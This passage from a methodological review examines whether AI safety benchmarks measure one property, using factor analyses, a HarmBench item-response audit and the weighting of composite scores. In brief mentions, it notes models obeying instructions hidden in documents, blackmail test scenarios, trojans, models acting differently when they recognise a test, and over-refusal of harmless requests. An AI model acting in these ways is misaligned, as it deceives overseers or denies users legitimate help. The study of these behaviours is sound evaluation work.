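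The truthfulness factor also has only two main benchmarks, but they use different scoring methods, so scoring is less likely to explain why they group together. The factor's name is still doubtful, because Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Capability may also contribute to the factor. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores closely followed capability, although they used a multiple-choice version and older models. Adding a few capability benchmarks to the factor analysis would show whether they load on this factor.

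Benchmarks can correlate even when they belong to nearly independent factors. AHB belongs to the refusal factor, yet it correlates at −0.56 with TruthfulQA. If each benchmark depended only on its own factor, that correlation would be close to zero. AHB therefore probably has a negative loading on the truthfulness factor too, and the table's division of benchmarks by factor omits some of the overlap.

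Of the 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 192 unrelated models would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also didn't adjust for model size or release date.

### Opposed benchmarks in one composite

Capability benchmarks generally all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called a positive manifold, but these safety benchmarks do not. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to show more over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful.

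The average correlation among all eight benchmarks is 0.10. An equally weighted sum would capture (1 + 7 × 0.10)/8 = 21% of their variance, compared with 12.5% for eight uncorrelated metrics. The same calculation gave 75% for the 12 capability tests that Ilić and Gignac analysed.

Averaging opposed benchmarks can produce odd results. For the three refusal benchmarks, the correlations are 0.89, −0.77 and −0.67. If one standardises the scores and adds them up, the variance of the total is 3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.9. The total's correlation with OR-Bench-Hard is then:

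(1 − 0.77 − 0.67) / √1.9 = −0.32

A model that answers more harmless requests tends to have a lower total, even though those answers add points to it. Models that do well on OR-Bench-Hard usually lose more points on the other two benchmarks than they gain on that one.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well 25 questions, chosen to suit each model, could reproduce the ranking on the full composite. For the plain average of the three benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three rewarded refusal. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard in the average of all eight benchmarks raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, this time with 25 questions chosen at random.

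Reversing a score makes the composite more consistent, but it also changes what the composite rewards. Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Usually tells harmful from harmless | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 62 |
| Often tells harmful from harmless | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 55 |

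The reversed average measures how readily a model refuses, so the useless model that refuses everything comes first. The plain average puts the most discerning model first, as most users would want. But because two of its three benchmarks reward refusal, it still ranks the useless model above the model in the bottom row.

The more consistent composite is therefore a good measure of strictness, but not the better measure of safety. Whether strictness is desirable depends on how one weighs harmful help against unhelpful refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any composite.

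### The HarmBench audit

Refusal of harmful requests looks like the best candidate for a single safety property, because developers train models specifically to do it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this property in the results of 81 language models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one score. Four of the five datasets could plausibly measure it.

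In three of the four datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. These saturated datasets barely separate the models, so differences in the HELM Safety average must come mostly from the other datasets. Of the four, only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, varied enough for a detailed analysis.

HarmBench had 398 usable items: 199 direct requests for harmful help (labelled "standard"), 99 requests set in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted several statistical models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest.

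They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model assigned to what happened. Lower is better. The last column below converts each log-loss into a typical value of p.

| Statistical model | Abilities | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| The same, plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
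| Any item may depend on either ability | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| One ability per type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| One ability per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The two-parameter model with one ability did much worse than the rest, but its result is probably misleading. In a further check, a simpler model in which every item has the same discrimination had a log-loss of 0.330. The two-parameter model includes it as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that the two-parameter model fitted the training data worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure didn't find the best solution.

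The fair comparison is therefore between 0.322 for the best one-ability model in the main analysis and 0.258 for the model with one ability per type of request. The three-ability model won on all five random divisions of the data. Stewart and colleagues prefer it to the seven-ability model because it predicts almost as well with fewer parameters. They claim only that one ability is too few, not that three is the true number.

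The abilities are related to different degrees:

| Pair of abilities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard and contextual requests | 0.785 |
| Contextual and copyright requests | 0.603 |
| Standard and copyright requests | 0.451 |

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items stand out because they depend mostly on memorisation, while the other items depend on whether the model classifies a request as harmful. A model that never memorised a song can't reproduce its lyrics, so it can pass a copyright item without refusing anything.

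They repeated the analysis without the copyright items to see whether these alone caused the result. The log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with separate abilities for standard and contextual requests. The two-ability model was again better on all five divisions of the data, but the gain of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the earlier 0.064 and raises the typical p only from about 75% to 76%. The one-ability model here was also the two-parameter version that had fitted badly on the full set, so even this small gain could be partly an artefact.

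There is therefore strong evidence that copyright requests differ from the rest, but weaker evidence for separating standard from contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues accept that the remaining gain doesn't establish two distinct properties. Still, a correlation of 0.785 is below the limit of about 0.85 that Sinharay's simulations suggested for useful subscores, and both groups have many questions. Separate scores could be worth reporting even if the two abilities have a common cause.

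### Differences between developers

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether individual items favoured one developer's models. If HarmBench measures only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing each item, whoever made them. A difference between models matched on this tendency is called differential item functioning.

Combining several abilities in one score can produce such differences. Suppose two developers' models have the same overall HarmBench score, but one developer's models do better on copyright items and the other's do better on direct requests. The first developer's models will pass more copyright items than their overall score predicts, so those items will look biased in their favour. Matching the models on copyright ability instead of overall score should remove the difference.

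The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched the models on a single HarmBench ability, 13 items showed a developer difference large enough to pass a strict test, but only one did when they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A different statistical test flagged 17 items with the single ability and 2 with the separate abilities.

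This is consistent with the single score mixing several abilities, but doesn't prove that it does. The researchers estimate the separate abilities from the same items they then test, so the estimates can absorb real differences between developers. Models from the same developer also share much of their training, so the 32 models are not independent.

The drop from 13 to 1 also depends on how strict the test is. A looser cutoff, which would flag each item by chance 5% of the time, flagged 94 items with the single score and 50 with the three separate scores. Chance alone would flag about 20. Separating the types of request therefore removed a good part of the developer differences, but probably not all.

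The results apply to HELM Safety's version of HarmBench. Two language models scored every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scoring method, or a more lenient cutoff, could produce a different factor structure.

### A model that assumes one ability

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used a one-dimensional model for a different purpose, to rank AI models with fewer questions. They fitted one "latent safety ability" to each of six safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. The rank correlation between this ability and the ordinary safety score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

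The 0.97 shows that the one-dimensional model reproduces the benchmark's ranking, which is all that Spagliardi and colleagues needed. It doesn't show that each benchmark measures one thing, because both rankings come from the same answers. The safety score is the share of items that a model passes, and the estimated ability is largely a weighted version of the same count. A test made up half of arithmetic and half of spelling could also give two nearly identical rankings. Unlike the HarmBench audit, this comparison doesn't test whether a second ability would improve the predictions.

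Calling the ability "safety" does not show what it measures. One of the six benchmarks is the biology part of WMDP, where a correct answer counts as unsafe. Given the correlation of −0.88 that Ren and colleagues found, a high "safety ability" on this benchmark may mainly mean that a model knows little biology. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests and still obey instructions hidden in a document.

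Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make the same assumption in the first stage of their factor analysis, by estimating one ability per benchmark for each model. If a benchmark mixes two abilities, the estimate will blend them, which could distort the factors. Their HarmBench estimates are probably less affected than it might seem, because the researchers probably left out the copyright items. They kept 296 items, close to the 298 that remain in the audit without copyright. In their second analysis, they fitted several abilities directly to the answers, without this assumption, and again rejected a single dimension.

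### The reply from defenders of a single score

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with using a single safety score, because ranking models doesn't require a single underlying property. Stewart and colleagues say that a composite can still rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes.

The HarmBench results give this reply some support. Predicting a 67% chance of passing for every model on every item gives a log-loss of about 0.63. The best one-ability model, which also accounts for item difficulty, reduces this to 0.32, and using three abilities reduces it to 0.26. One ability and item difficulty together therefore achieve more than four-fifths of the improvement. For a rough comparison of models on HarmBench, the remaining improvement may not justify the extra complexity.

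Some comparisons also don't depend on the weights. In the results from Wang and colleagues, o3-mini scored higher than Mistral-Large on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so it scores higher on any average of the three with positive weights. A buyer choosing between those two models could safely use a single score. The ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Large does depend on the weights, because Llama-3.1-8B is far ahead on AgentHarm and far behind on the other two.

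Low correlations could also come from poor measurement, such as noisy benchmarks, different scoring methods or too few models in common. Better benchmarks might correlate more strongly. The high correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench shows that this is possible for refusal. But noise can't explain the strong negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, since random errors pull correlations towards zero.

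The best defence of a composite safety score is to treat it as formative, meaning that it is defined by its components rather than by a shared underlying factor. A company may want a model that refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth, whether or not these behaviours correlate across models.

This supports having a composite, but it makes the choice of weights much more important. Changing two weights from 50/50 to 70/30 hardly alters the ranking when the metrics correlate strongly. When two benchmarks correlate at −0.7, as HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard roughly do, the same change produces a composite that correlates at only 0.72 with the original. The weight a publisher gives over-refusal in a safety average therefore has a large effect on the ranking. Separate minimum scores for harmful help and over-refusal would avoid trading one against the other, though someone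 would still have to set them.

### Behaviour and risks outside the benchmarks

Factor analysis can find dimensions only among the metrics it is given. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks, none of which tests a model acting as an agent, so their factors can't show whether resistance to hidden instructions is a separate ability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), among other areas, because these had no well-established benchmarks. If a new benchmark measured a risk unrelated to refusal or truthfulness, the number of dimensions could rise even if the models stayed the same.

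These methods also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all the models fail an item, it can't correlate with anything, so researchers normally remove it before the analysis, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues both did. This is sensible when comparing models, but the removed items may include some of the most serious failures.

None of these studies measured harm in actual use. Wang and colleagues used fictional blackmail scenarios and state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say that reproducing a benchmark's scores doesn't show that the benchmark predicts how safe a model will be in use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

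To test that prediction, researchers would have to follow a set of models after release and record how often each one helped with a harmful request, refused a harmless one or caused damage while acting as an agent. They could then check whether the separate safety scores predicted those outcomes better than the average did. They would need to adjust for differences in who uses each model and for what, since a model that receives more dangerous requests has more chances to fail.
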